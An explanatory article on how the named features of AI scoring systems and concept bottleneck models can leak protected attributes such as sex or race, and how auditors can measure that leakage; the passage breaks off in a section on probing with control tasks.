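# Protected attributes hidden in the interpretable features of AI scoring systems

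## What does it mean for an interpretable feature to leak a protected attribute?

A scoring system is a model that gives each person or item a number or class that someone uses to make a decision. Banks use scoring systems to decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate, and employers use them to decide which applications a recruiter will read. Law or policy restricts how much such decisions may depend on certain characteristics, called protected attributes, such as race, sex and age.

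Many scoring systems use interpretable features, which are inputs or intermediate values that have names people understand and that operators cite when explaining a score. A lender's model might rate applicants on "steady employment", "length of residence" and "debt relative to income". A hiring model might use a resume and its references to rate a candidate on "relevant experience", "no gaps in employment" and "strong recommendation letter". Neither list includes race or sex, but an applicant's values for these features can still reveal either one. A feature leaks a protected attribute when knowing the feature's value lets someone guess the attribute more accurately than they could without it.

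### Why a readable list looks safe

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator of consumer lending, publishes sample letters for lenders to send to applicants they reject. The checklist of reasons in CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* includes "Temporary or irregular employment", "Length of employment" and "Limited credit experience". Race and sex appear only in a notice that federal law forbids lenders to discriminate on them. Lenders must give the reasons they relied on, and ticking the closest available reason when they relied on another doesn't meet the requirement. An applicant or a regulator can see that no protected attribute is among the listed reasons.

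People conclude from such a list that a model cannot discriminate on race if it never receives race as an input. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MS&E 125, calls this the "folk theory" of fair machine learning. Researchers call the practice of leaving out protected attributes "fairness through unawareness." It rules out a model that openly marks people down for their group. A reviewer can check for it in minutes, but the check works only if the reviewer knows what each feature stands for.

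*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler et al., 2023) tested whether people know about such leaks. In the study, 350 participants judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university instead, which was sometimes a women's college. Part of each group also saw a chart of how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction.

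The chart helped participants notice that the model was unfair when the profile included gender. When university replaced gender, the chart had no significant effect on how fair they thought the model was. Participants could read the word "university" but did not know that it stood in for gender. In both versions, those who saw the chart accepted fewer women than those who did not. Decisions in the university version became fairer when the researchers combined the chart with a warning that the model was biased and that one feature can stand in for another. The participants were crowdworkers, and the researchers had added invented genders and universities to real loan records, so the size of the effect may be different at a bank.

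### Redundant encoding

In that experiment, university is a proxy, meaning a feature that is not the protected attribute but carries information about it. Calling a feature a proxy does not by itself imply wrongdoing. A single feature can be a strong proxy, as a first name on a resume is for gender. A combination of features can be one too, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives a person's browsing history as an example.

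When the remaining features together still contain a removed attribute, they form a redundant encoding of it. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), an early paper on the subject, lists this as a way to discriminate, in which a test that is equivalent in practice replaces an explicit test for group membership. In its example of a social network, deleting the fields for a man's sex and for whom he is interested in almost surely does not hide that he is gay, because the sexual preferences of his male friends predict it. A redundant encoding can affect decisions even if nobody knows it exists.

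Many features that each weakly predict a protected attribute can together predict it accurately. Suppose two groups of equal size differ on each feature by only a fifth of a standard deviation, and the features are independent within each group. The best guess of a person's group from one feature is right 54% of the time. From 100 features it is right 84% of the time, and from 400 it is right 98% of the time. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, explains why deleting a protected attribute from the data may therefore change little. If the model was using the attribute and there are many other features, the retrained model will learn a combination of them that substitutes for it, and the new classifier will be essentially the same as the old one.

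A model can learn to use sex or race whenever the attribute helps predict the training labels, and past discrimination can make it predictive. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applicants, using its own earlier admission files as training data. The school's selectors had apparently been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced that bias. Label bias is systematic error in the training labels that favors one group. When the labels are biased against women, a model can match them more closely by inferring who is a woman.

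Meanwhile, lenders have started using more information about applicants. Gillis (2022), in *Input Fallacy*, describes a car-loan company that went from using a few characteristics to using 2,700, and other lenders that look at schooling, rent, phone bills or the type of device an applicant uses. In *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, a discussion paper from staff of the French banking and insurance supervisor, Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026) conclude that AI has made fairness through unawareness "largely obsolete".

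Dropping the protected attribute has had mixed results on real data, and it does not reliably make models fairer. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) reports results from four policy settings. The models became somewhat fairer in education crowdfunding and in predicting student outcomes, but disparities remained in both. In housing safety, dropping the attribute had no effect. In a mental health program for jail inmates, removing race made the models slightly less fair on average. Leaving the attribute out also does not determine which group will be worse off. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lending platform, in an industry whose algorithms exclude race and gender. Loans to men and to Black borrowers earned lower profits than loans to other groups, which suggests that these borrowers received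 relatively favorable prices.

A better argument for interpretable features than the folk theory is that a small set of features, chosen by hand to be roughly independent, may contain no good substitute for the protected attribute, as *Classification* concedes. A dozen named features are much closer to that than 2,700 columns are. But the argument assumes that the number a model computes for "steady employment" contains only what those words describe.

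### Proxy correlation and excess leakage

A feature can leak a protected attribute in two ways, which call for different remedies. In proxy correlation, the feature's true value carries information about the protected attribute because that value differs between groups. For example, if the labor market leaves fewer women than men with steady jobs, even a perfectly accurate record of who has a steady job helps predict a person's sex. Excess leakage is information about the protected attribute that the model adds to its computed feature, beyond what the true value carries.

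In an invented example, a lender has 100 female and 100 male applicants, and 60 of the women and 80 of the men have steady employment. The lender's model takes each application as input and estimates, as a number between 0 and 1, how likely the applicant is to have steady employment.

| True value of "steady employment" | Women | Men | Model's output for women | Model's output for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
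| Yes | 60 | 80 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| No | 40 | 20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

With the true values, someone who knows only whether an applicant has steady employment does best to guess "man" for every yes and "woman" for every no. These guesses are right for 80 men and 40 women, or 120 of the 200 people (60%), compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Mutual information expresses the same thing in bits, as the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing the other. The formula is I(A; F) = H(A) + H(F) − H(A, F), where A is the protected attribute, F is the feature and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The sex of a random applicant has an entropy of 1 bit, like a fair coin toss. The feature, which is true for 70% of applicants, has an entropy of 0.881 bits, and the pair has 1.846. The true feature therefore contains 1 + 0.881 − 1.846 = 0.035 bits of information about sex, a small amount that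 represents the whole proxy correlation.

When the model's outputs are rounded to yes or no, all 200 predictions are correct, so a reviewer who checks the model's accuracy will find no flaw in the feature. But the model gives 0.85 or 0.15 only to women and 0.95 or 0.05 only to men, so anyone who sees an applicant's output knows the applicant's sex. The output therefore carries 1 bit of information about sex, the most it could carry. Of that bit, 0.035 is proxy correlation and 0.965 is excess leakage. A model can learn to produce such decimals in ordinary training, without anyone intending it.

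Comparing group averages would not expose the problem either. The average output is 0.57 for women and 0.77 for men, a difference of 0.20, which matches the difference between the true rates of 60% and 80%. The model's confidence reveals a person's sex, because its outputs for men are 0.45 away from the midpoint of 0.5 and its outputs for women are 0.35 away, whichever side of the midpoint they fall on.

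A third measure, AUC, is common in tests for leakage, and Ceccon and colleagues use it to grade how strong proxies are. It is the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, with ties counting half, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. Ranking applicants by the true feature gives an AUC of 60% for identifying men. Ranking them by the model's raw output gives 80%, because the 80 men at 0.95 rank above every woman and the 20 men at 0.05 rank below every woman. Only a classifier that uses the distance from 0.5 reaches 100%. The amount of leakage a test finds therefore depends on the classifier, and a low figure may only mean that the classifier was too simple.

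A model's outputs can reveal more about a protected attribute than the labels it was trained on. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained one classifier to guess the gender of the person in a photograph from the image's correct labels, and another to guess it from an image model's outputs for those labels. On COCO, a collection of photographs with labeled objects, the first classifier was right 67.7% of the time and the second 70.5%, where chance is 50%. They then discarded images until each label occurred about equally often with men and with women. Accuracy from the correct labels fell to 53.2%, but accuracy from the outputs of a model trained on the balanced images was still 63.2%. On imSitu, a collection with labeled actions, the figures after balancing were 54.0% and 74.8%.

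A model that makes mistakes should leak less than the correct labels do, so Wang and colleagues also compared each model with labels to which they had added random errors until the accuracy matched. On the balanced sets, the models leaked more than these labels by 10.4 percentage points for COCO and 21.6 for imSitu. However, the labels were yes or no, while the classifier saw the model's outputs as continuous scores. The excess therefore combines leakage from the model's mistakes with leakage from the extra detail in its scores, and in the lending example that detail alone accounted for all of it.

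### Three questions to keep apart

A feature leaks sex if it contains information about a person's sex. Whether the score uses that information, and whether any such use is justified, are separate questions. People often confuse the three. For example, a reviewer who finds a proxy may conclude that the score discriminates, or a lender who can defend a feature by its name may consider the matter settled.

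A feature can carry information about a protected attribute without the decision using it. Suppose the lender in the example approves everyone whose output is above 0.5. The decimals still identify every applicant's sex, but the lender approves exactly the people who have steady employment. It approves 60% of women and 80% of men, and the whole gap comes from the proxy correlation between sex and steady employment. If the lender then raises the cutoff to 0.9 to be stricter, it approves the same 80 men and no women. The model, the feature and its name have not changed, and the feature's yes-or-no accuracy is still perfect, but among people with steady jobs the decision now depends on sex.

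Researchers can test whether a decision maker, human or machine, uses a protected attribute without access to its internal workings. In a correspondence experiment, a researcher submits applications that differ only in signals of group membership and compares the results. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with close to 5,000 invented resumes. They took distinctively White and distinctively African-American first names from Massachusetts birth records, asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, dropped the names that people misread, and randomly assigned the rest to the resumes.

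Employers called back 9.65% of the resumes with White names and 6.45% of those with African-American names. In that sample, it would take about eight more years of work experience to make up the difference. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned the names at random, so nothing else on the resume can account for the gap. A stronger resume also helped applicants with White names more, raising their callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8%. For African-American names, the rate rose only from 6.2% to 6.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Addresses were also assigned at random, and those in wealthier or Whiter neighborhoods brought more callbacks. The employers were responding to two proxies, name and address, and address looks much more innocent.

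The design has limits, most of which the two economists acknowledge. A name suggests race without stating it, so some employers may not have noticed, and many African-Americans do not have a distinctive name. The study measured callbacks rather than job offers. A name might also suggest social class, although callbacks for particular names showed little relation to the education of mothers who had chosen them. Another limit matters for interpretable features. Because both versions of a resume carry comparable work histories, comparing names cannot detect any disadvantage that reaches people through the work history itself.

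Deciding whether a use is justified takes judgment, which measurement can inform but not replace. Chhun and colleagues make a similar distinction using three terms. A disparity is any systematic difference in a model's results across groups, and a loan model that uses income will produce one wherever incomes differ between groups. A bias is a disparity that departs from a stated standard, such as equal accuracy. Discrimination is a bias that is unacceptable given the context, the harm and the law. Statistics can establish a disparity, but someone has to choose and defend the standard for calling it a bias.

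The lender with the cutoff at 0.5 can argue in its defense that people with steady jobs are more likely to repay. Critics may answer that the job market is itself unfair to women, or that another measure would predict repayment equally well with a smaller gap. This dispute is about the proxy correlation, and either side could be right. Gillis notes that about a fifth of US adults had no credit score in 2010, and that a lender that uses other data, including proxies, may be able to lend to some of them.

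The lender with the cutoff at 0.9 cannot use the same defense, because the women it turns away have steady jobs. It could argue, perhaps correctly, that the extra information in the decimals improves its predictions. But it would then be defending the use of sex, which its list of features had seemed to rule out.

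## How can a concept bottleneck carry information its concepts do not name?

In the lending example, the decimals of the "steady employment" output reveal every applicant's sex, although nobody designed them to. Much of what researchers know about how ordinary training produces such decimals comes from concept bottleneck models (CBMs), which predict named concepts from the input and then use those concepts to predict the outcome. The standard version comes from a 2020 paper by Koh and colleagues. A typical task is identifying a bird's species in a photograph from concepts such as wing color and bill shape. A lender's CBM would use a loan application to score the applicant on "steady employment" and a handful of other concepts, then compute the chance of repayment from those scores.

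### Two stages and three ways to train them

The concept predictor, g, turns an input x into predicted concepts ĉ = g(x), and the label predictor, f, turns those into a predicted outcome f(ĉ). Because the label predictor never receives the input itself, people expect the concepts to account for the whole prediction. The design also allows interventions, in which a user corrects a concept value that the model got wrong and the label predictor computes a new outcome.

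A CBM with hard concepts passes each concept on as yes or no. A CBM with soft concepts passes each one on as a probability or another continuous score, such as a logit (the unbounded number that a model converts into a probability).

Training requires examples with recorded values for the true concepts c and the true outcome, or label, y. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes the three standard training procedures. In its notation, the loss L_c measures errors in the concepts and the loss L_y measures errors in the label.

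| Training | Concept predictor g minimizes | Label predictor f minimizes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_c(g(x), c) | L_y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | L_c(g(x), c) | L_y(f(g(x)), y), with g already fixed |
| Joint | λ L_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y) | the same sum, at the same time |

In independent training, the label predictor learns from true yes-or-no concept values, so it cannot learn what the decimals in the concept predictor's outputs mean. In sequential training, it learns from those decimal outputs. In joint training, errors in predicting the label also change the concept predictor. The number λ sets how much the concepts count relative to the label, and at λ = 0 the concept names have no influence on training.

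### Why training fills the decimals

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates the effect of joint training with a model that has to tell cats from dogs using the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so the true concepts can't distinguish them. But the concept predictor can learn to score fur slightly above tail for cats and tail slightly above fur for dogs. The label predictor can then identify the animal by comparing the two scores.

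An invented example shows how little this can raise the concept loss. Suppose the training data record fur for 95% of cats and 95% of dogs, and tails at the same rates, and the model cannot tell which animals are the exceptions. The concept loss is lowest when the model outputs 0.95 for both concepts every time. The label predictor can then only guess, and its average loss is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Now suppose the concept predictor outputs 0.96 for fur and 0.94 for tail when it sees a cat, and the reverse for a dog. The concept loss rises by about 0.002. A label predictor that multiplies the difference between the two scores by 250 gives the right animal a probability of 99.3%, and its loss falls to 0.007.

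With λ = 1, joint training therefore lowers the label loss by 0.686 and raises the concept loss by 0.002. The shift would still reduce the total loss until λ reached about 300, and a smaller shift combined with larger weights in the label predictor would raise the concept loss even less. Every concept prediction still rounds to the same yes or no as before.

Because of leakage, an intervention that corrects a concept score can make the prediction worse. Suppose a user looks at a photograph of a dog and correctly raises "fur" from 0.94 to 1. Fur now scores above tail, and the model changes its answer to "cat". Havasi and colleagues describe this loss of accuracy as one of two harms from leakage. The other is that a user can never be sure whether a score reflects the concept or a code for something else.

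Leakage can occur without joint training. Margeloiu and colleagues had suggested in 2021 that training the concept predictor without the label would reduce the problem. Later that year, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every four and every five, then trained a concept predictor on just two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both were false for every remaining image. They then froze the concept predictor and trained a label predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using the concept predictor's two outputs. The true concepts could give no better than 50% accuracy, but the outputs gave 69%.

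A concept's probability can carry extra information because it depends on how far an image lies from the model's boundary between yes and no. Images that are all "not a four" lie at different distances, and those distances reflect what the images look like. The "four" output correlated strongly (−0.72) with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. A concept predictor that has never seen a repayment record could likewise produce "steady employment" scores that differ by sex if men and women described similar jobs in different words.

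### An OR task and two scores for leakage

Parisini and colleagues built a small artificial task in which leakage is easy to see. Each example has two yes-or-no concepts, and the label is yes if at least one concept is yes. They trained one hard CBM and two soft ones, then plotted the scores for concept 1.

In the hard CBM, the scores formed one cluster near 0 and another near 1, apart from some uncertain examples near 0.5. In the soft CBM with λ = 1, the scores within each cluster also varied with the label and with concept 2. Rounding these scores gave about the same concept accuracy as the hard model, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the difference. With λ = 0.01, the score for concept 1 strongly predicted both the label and concept 2, and its distribution resembled that of the label more than that of the concept. In this task, the label depends entirely on concept 2 when concept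 1 is false, so raising the score for concept 1 whenever concept 2 is true helps the label predictor.

From this they distinguish two types of leakage. In concepts-task leakage, a predicted concept contains more information about the label than the true concept does. In interconcept leakage, predicted concepts contain more information about each other than the true ones do. Each type has a score, where I is mutual information and H is entropy:

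CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y))

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, and its ICL is the average over pairs of different concepts. Suppose that in the OR task the two concepts are independent and each is true half the time. The label then has an entropy of 0.811 bits, and the true value of concept 1 provides 0.311 bits of information about the label, or 38% of that entropy. If the score for concept 1 copied the label, it would provide 100%, and its CTL would be 0.62.

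To test the scores, Parisini and colleagues trained soft CBMs of varying leakiness on eight datasets: six versions of artificial tasks, one set of bird photographs and one of skin lesions. They replaced each model's predicted concepts with the true ones and measured how far its accuracy fell below that of a label predictor trained on true concepts. CTL correlated with this shortfall on every dataset, with coefficients from 0.49 on skin lesions to 0.84 on images of three-dimensional shapes. ICL's coefficients ranged from 0.41 to 0.86, and on three of the eight datasets the correlation was too weak to rule out chance. CTL did better than an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, on all eight datasets. The older score was slightly ahead of ICL on three datasets in the paper's figures, although Parisini and colleagues write that ICL also did better on all eight.

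Two models show why such scores are useful. Both had 100% accuracy on concepts and labels in the shapes task. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model lost no accuracy and the other lost 67 percentage points. Agreement with intervention results is only a partial test of the scores, though. Parisini and colleagues note that poor performance under intervention always indicates leakage in a CBM, but good performance does not rule it out.

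Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a different measure, I(y; ĉ | c), which is the information the predicted concepts add about the label when all the true concepts are already known. They estimate it by comparing a classifier that predicts the label from the true concepts with one that uses both the true and predicted concepts. They tested the measure only on artificial data. The estimates mostly fell as the researchers reduced the leakage they had built in, but they depended on the type of classifier, and some were negative, although the true value cannot be.

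The two measures can disagree. In the OR task, the true concepts determine the label, so the conditional measure of Makonnen and colleagues is zero however much the score for concept 1 reveals. CTL is positive because it compares that score only with the true value of concept 1. CTL therefore better shows whether a single concept means what its name suggests, while the conditional measure shows whether the whole bottleneck carries information that no concept names.

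### What makes leakage worse

Parisini and colleagues varied the design of their models to see what increased leakage, and found that weak concept supervision was one cause. Leakage fell as they raised λ, but it leveled off above zero. Above a λ of about 10, some models failed to learn the task and others began to leak more again. Tuning λ can reduce leakage in a soft CBM but usually cannot eliminate it.

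Leakage can also occur because a concept's representation can hold more information than the concept needs. A yes-or-no concept needs one bit. Models that passed on logits leaked more than models that passed on probabilities, and raising λ helped them less. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers, can hold even more information. Parisini and colleagues cite earlier tests in which such models identified birds about as accurately after researchers had removed up to 90% of the concepts, so the accuracy must have come from information the concepts do not name.

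Incomplete concept lists also cause leakage, and for protected attributes this may be the most important cause. Havasi and colleagues defined a completeness score, I(y; c)/I(y; c, x), which is the share of the available information about the label that the true concepts contain. When the share is low, a soft model can predict the label much better by also encoding the missing information in its concept scores. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with three independent concepts and a label that was yes if at least two were true. They jointly trained a CBM with only two of the concepts. A network given the true values of those two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875, but the CBM reached 0.999. Each of the CBM's two concept scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. Parisini and colleagues later removed concepts in five datasets at three levels of λ, and leakage rose in 14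 of the 15 cases.

A protected attribute can be the missing concept. If the labels are past decisions by loan officers who were harder on women, a list of concepts that leaves out sex is incomplete, and joint training favors a concept predictor that encodes information about sex in the listed concepts. Excess leakage can therefore arise when the labels are biased and the list looks safe because it omits the protected attribute.

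A label predictor that is too simple has a similar effect. Designers often choose a linear one, which adds up weighted concepts, because people can read the weights. When the true relationship between concepts and label was not linear, leakage rose in 7 of the 9 cases that Parisini and colleagues tried. The concept scores had encoded complexity that the label predictor could not represent, so the simpler predictor made the scores harder to read.

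Some designs openly let information bypass the concepts through a side channel of extra, unnamed values. Havasi and colleagues proposed one as a remedy, with yes-or-no values that the user could switch off. They reasoned that information missing from the concepts would do less damage in a separate channel than in the concept scores. But Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, found that models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on side channels, even when adding two handwritten digits, a task for which the named concepts were sufficient. Debot and Marra measure reliance by the share of predictions that stay the same when the side channel is off, and they add a penalty to the training loss for predictions that change.

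In one of their tests, a linear model predicted whether a celebrity in a photograph was young. Without the penalty, many of its largest weights were on unnamed values. With the penalty, the large weights were on concepts such as gray hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%, so most of what the side channel did in this test was unnecessary.

### From the label to a protected attribute

Published definitions of leakage concern the label and the other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes the condition for leakage about the label as I(ĉᵢ; Y) > I(cᵢ; Y). Putting a protected attribute A in the place of Y gives a test for excess leakage:

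I(ĉᵢ; A) > I(cᵢ; A)

This applies the published definition, which was not written with protected attributes in mind. The right-hand side is the proxy correlation, and the difference between the two sides is the excess, which was 0.965 bits in the lending example. An auditor should also run the comparison on all the concepts together, because a group of scores can reveal an attribute that none of them reveals alone. The cat-and-dog model came close to this, since it encoded information in the difference between two scores.

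The comparison requires the true concepts, which a bank or employer may not have. It also tests only whether the scores carry the attribute. Whether the label predictor uses the attribute depends on how the model was trained. After joint or sequential training, the label predictor may have learned to decode the attribute. After independent training it has not, but if it receives soft scores, it will still treat an applicant scored 0.95 differently from one scored 0.85.

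Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, trained concept bottleneck models (CBMs) to predict a protected attribute, the recorded gender of celebrities in photographs, from 39 other concepts, such as hair color and glasses. They ordered the concepts from least to most related to gender and added them one at a time, comparing how well a simple classifier could predict gender from the concepts' true values and from the values the CBM predicted. Their leakage score is 0 if the predicted values never did better than the true ones, and 1 at the maximum possible leakage.

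An ordinary CBM trained on human annotations scored 0.41, with "big lips" and "bald" contributing the most. A model that learned its concepts from an AI system's annotations scored 0.92. Training directly rewarded both models for revealing gender, so these scores are probably higher than they would be for a label such as repayment, which is only partly related to gender. They still show that concepts with innocuous names can carry a lot of information about a protected attribute.

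### What hard concepts remove and what they leave

Papers disagree on whether rounding concept values to yes or no prevents leakage. Parisini and colleagues state that hard CBMs, which they define as independently trained models with yes-or-no concepts, cannot leak by definition. The CTL and ICL scores they measured for such models were indistinguishable from zero. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the data than one might expect. Makonnen and colleagues cite this as evidence that hard concepts leak too, though less.

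Much of this disagreement is about what counts as leakage. Perfectly accurate hard concepts can still redundantly encode sex or race. Parisini and colleagues don't count this information as leakage, because they first subtract what the true concepts carry, and rounding doesn't reduce this information.

Hard concepts can also have excess leakage if the model makes different errors for different groups. Suppose two versions of the lender's model output only yes or no for "steady employment", and each gets 20 of the 200 applicants wrong.

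| | Women marked "yes" | Men marked "yes" | Information about sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 60 | 80 | 0.035 bits |
| Model that misses 20 women with steady jobs | 40 | 80 | 0.125 bits |
| Model that misses 20 men with steady jobs | 60 | 60 | 0 bits |

The model that misses women has 0.090 bits of excess leakage even though its concept values have no decimals. A model might make this error if, for example, it counted maternity leave as a gap in employment. The model that misses men seems to have negative excess leakage, because its errors happen to cancel the true difference between the groups. But among people with steady jobs, it marks every woman "yes" and a quarter of the men "no". Comparing totals cannot detect this, but a conditional measure like that of Makonnen and colleagues can, with sex in place of the label. That measure, I(ĉ; A | c), is 0.090 bits for this model, so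 an auditor who has the true concepts should compute both.

Concept probabilities can also affect the score in a model called "hard". In the hard CBMs that Havasi and colleagues describe, the label predictor accepts only yes-or-no values, but the model draws those values at random according to the concept probabilities and averages the resulting predictions. Suppose the label predictor gives people with steady jobs a 90% chance of repaying and everyone else 50%. A man whose concept probability is 0.95 then gets an average of 88%, and a woman at 0.85 gets 84%, although both have steady jobs. To prevent this, a model has to round each concept probability to 0 or 1 before it computes the score.

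Researchers have often accepted leakage because hard concepts reduce accuracy. Park's *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, a preprint from November 2026, repeats that hard CBMs often lose accuracy, but the losses in its own comparison are small. The hard CBM was 0.3 points less accurate than the soft one on bird species and 1.3 points less accurate on everyday images in 100 categories. Park's new model, which also uses yes-or-no concepts but accounts for which ones tend to occur together, identified 72.4% of the birds correctly, compared with 67.5% for the soft CBM. The bird dataset has 112 concepts, which together describe the species almost completely. Hard concepts can reduce accuracy much more when the list of concepts is short.

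### The defense of benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should learn to control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Annotating concepts is expensive, and nobody can list in advance everything a task will require, so the input nearly always contains information about the label that the concepts lack, measured by I(Y; X | C). A model that uses only the concepts cannot use this information and will be less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that people will not adopt such models, because they put accuracy first, and that a useful CBM therefore has to let the missing information in.

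Leakage counts as benign in this account if each concept's representation can be split into a part that stands for the concept and a residual, and if two conditions hold. Sufficiency requires the residuals R to contain the information about the label Y that the input X provides beyond the concepts C, so that I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). Localization requires the information that a concept contributes about the label to be in the part that a user changes during an intervention. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures errors in the predicted label after every concept has been set to its true value. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, minimizing this term maximizes sufficiency. It only hypothesizes that localization follows, on the grounds that neural networks tend to find the simplest solution and that the simplest solution here is a localized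 one.

The main experiments used bird photographs with 22 of the 112 concepts. An independently trained CBM, which leaks very little, identified 47.61% of the birds. A model with 500 additional unnamed values and the new loss term identified 73.31%. It predicted the concepts about as well, and correcting its concepts improved its accuracy further. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, close to the 4.45 for two independently trained CBMs that differed only in their random starting points. Without the new loss term, the overlap was 2.01. Correcting concepts gave similar results on four other image tasks.

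These results refute the claim that leakage always makes interventions useless. They are weaker evidence that the leaky model reaches its predictions in the same way as the other model. The comparison covers five of the 522 weights per species, and many small weights can add up to a large effect, as many weak proxies do. Something outside the 22 concepts must also account for the 26 additional points of accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can explain everything when the concepts are incomplete, and that a partial explanation is still useful. This is persuasive for birds, but a lender has to give the reasons it relied on, and only a model without leakage can base its decisions solely on the listed reasons.

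Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leaked information may include spurious correlations that lead to violations of fairness and privacy. Espinosa Zarlenga calls these concerns legitimate but sets them aside because such shortcuts affect neural networks in general. That is true, but people choose a concept bottleneck model for lending or hiring partly because they expect its concepts to keep such shortcuts out.

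The definition of benign leakage does not exclude protected attributes either. Suppose again that the labels come from loan officers who were harder on women, and that applications reveal sex. Sex then carries information about the label that the concepts lack, so sufficiency requires the residuals to contain it. The leakage would meet both conditions and count as benign. Interventions would not expose it, because a user who corrects every concept in a woman's application leaves the residuals unchanged. Using her sex would raise the model's measured accuracy after those corrections, since the test compares its predictions with the same biased decisions.

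## How do you test whether a feature carries a protected attribute?

Correcting a model's concepts may not expose a leak, so an auditor has to look for the protected attribute directly. The auditor needs a sample of people, the feature values the model computed for them, and a record of each person's sex, race or age. A test measures how strongly the features are associated with the attribute. Each test can detect only some kinds of relationship, so a negative result is evidence against only those kinds.

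### Correlation and mutual information

The simplest test is the correlation between one feature and the attribute, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how well a straight line describes their relationship. If it is too far from zero to be chance, the feature carries information about the attribute. A correlation near zero does not rule this out, because a feature can reveal which group people belong to even when the group averages are the same.

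In the lending example, being a man has a correlation of 0.22 with the true value of "steady employment" and 0.27 with the model's decimal output. An auditor who compared these correlations would see little difference, although only the output reveals every applicant's sex.

Mutual information detects relationships of any shape. It is zero only if the feature and the attribute are independent, and in this example it rises from 0.035 bits to 1 bit. It is hard to estimate from a sample when the feature is a decimal. Auditors often sort the values into bins and count. If the lender's auditor used two bins, above and below 0.5, the estimate for the output would fall back to 0.035 bits. If the bins were so narrow that each held one applicant, the estimate would be 1 bit even for random numbers, because every bin would contain only one sex.

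A permutation test guards against the second error. The auditor shuffles the sex labels among the applicants many times and recomputes the estimate each time. If the real labels give a higher estimate than nearly all the shuffled ones, the feature carries information about sex. If they don't, the test may have missed information because the bins were too coarse or the sample too small, and the feature may still reveal sex when combined with others.

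### Reconstruction from all features together

A reconstruction test checks whether the features reveal a protected attribute in combination. The auditor trains a second model to predict the attribute from all the features, then measures how well it predicts for people who were not in its training data. Ceccon and colleagues ran this test on several public datasets. The AUC for gender was 0.93 in Adult, a dataset of census records on income, and above 0.99 in a set of chest X-rays. For race it was only 0.69 in COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants, and 0.68 in census data on employment.

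These differences mattered when the researchers added label bias. They changed every favorable training label in the disadvantaged group to an unfavorable one, then compared how often the model recognized people in each group who deserved the favorable outcome. In Adult, the gap between men and women rose from 0.08 to 0.55. In the employment data, where race was hard to reconstruct, the gap rose only from 0.05 to 0.09. A model that can tell the groups apart can reproduce a bias against one of them without making more errors about the other.

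A high AUC on new people shows that the features together carry the attribute, at least in the population that the sample represents. A low AUC means only that the model the auditor tried predicted the attribute poorly, as the lending example showed. Ceccon and colleagues used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, on the census and court records, so their AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69 are minimums that a more flexible model might exceed.

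Auditors can make a negative result more convincing by trying several kinds of models and checking that the test finds a leak they planted. Ceccon and colleagues ran this check by adding a feature made of the protected attribute plus random noise, in several strengths.

### Control tasks

Using a more powerful model raises the opposite worry, that a high score reflects what the second model has learned for itself. Language model researchers call this second model a probe and train it on the numbers inside the language model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if those numbers preserve everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. A probe might predict an applicant's gender from a hiring model's internal representation of a resume just because that representation still contains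 the first name.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the language model ELMo. For comparison, they created a control task in which each word in the vocabulary was given a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

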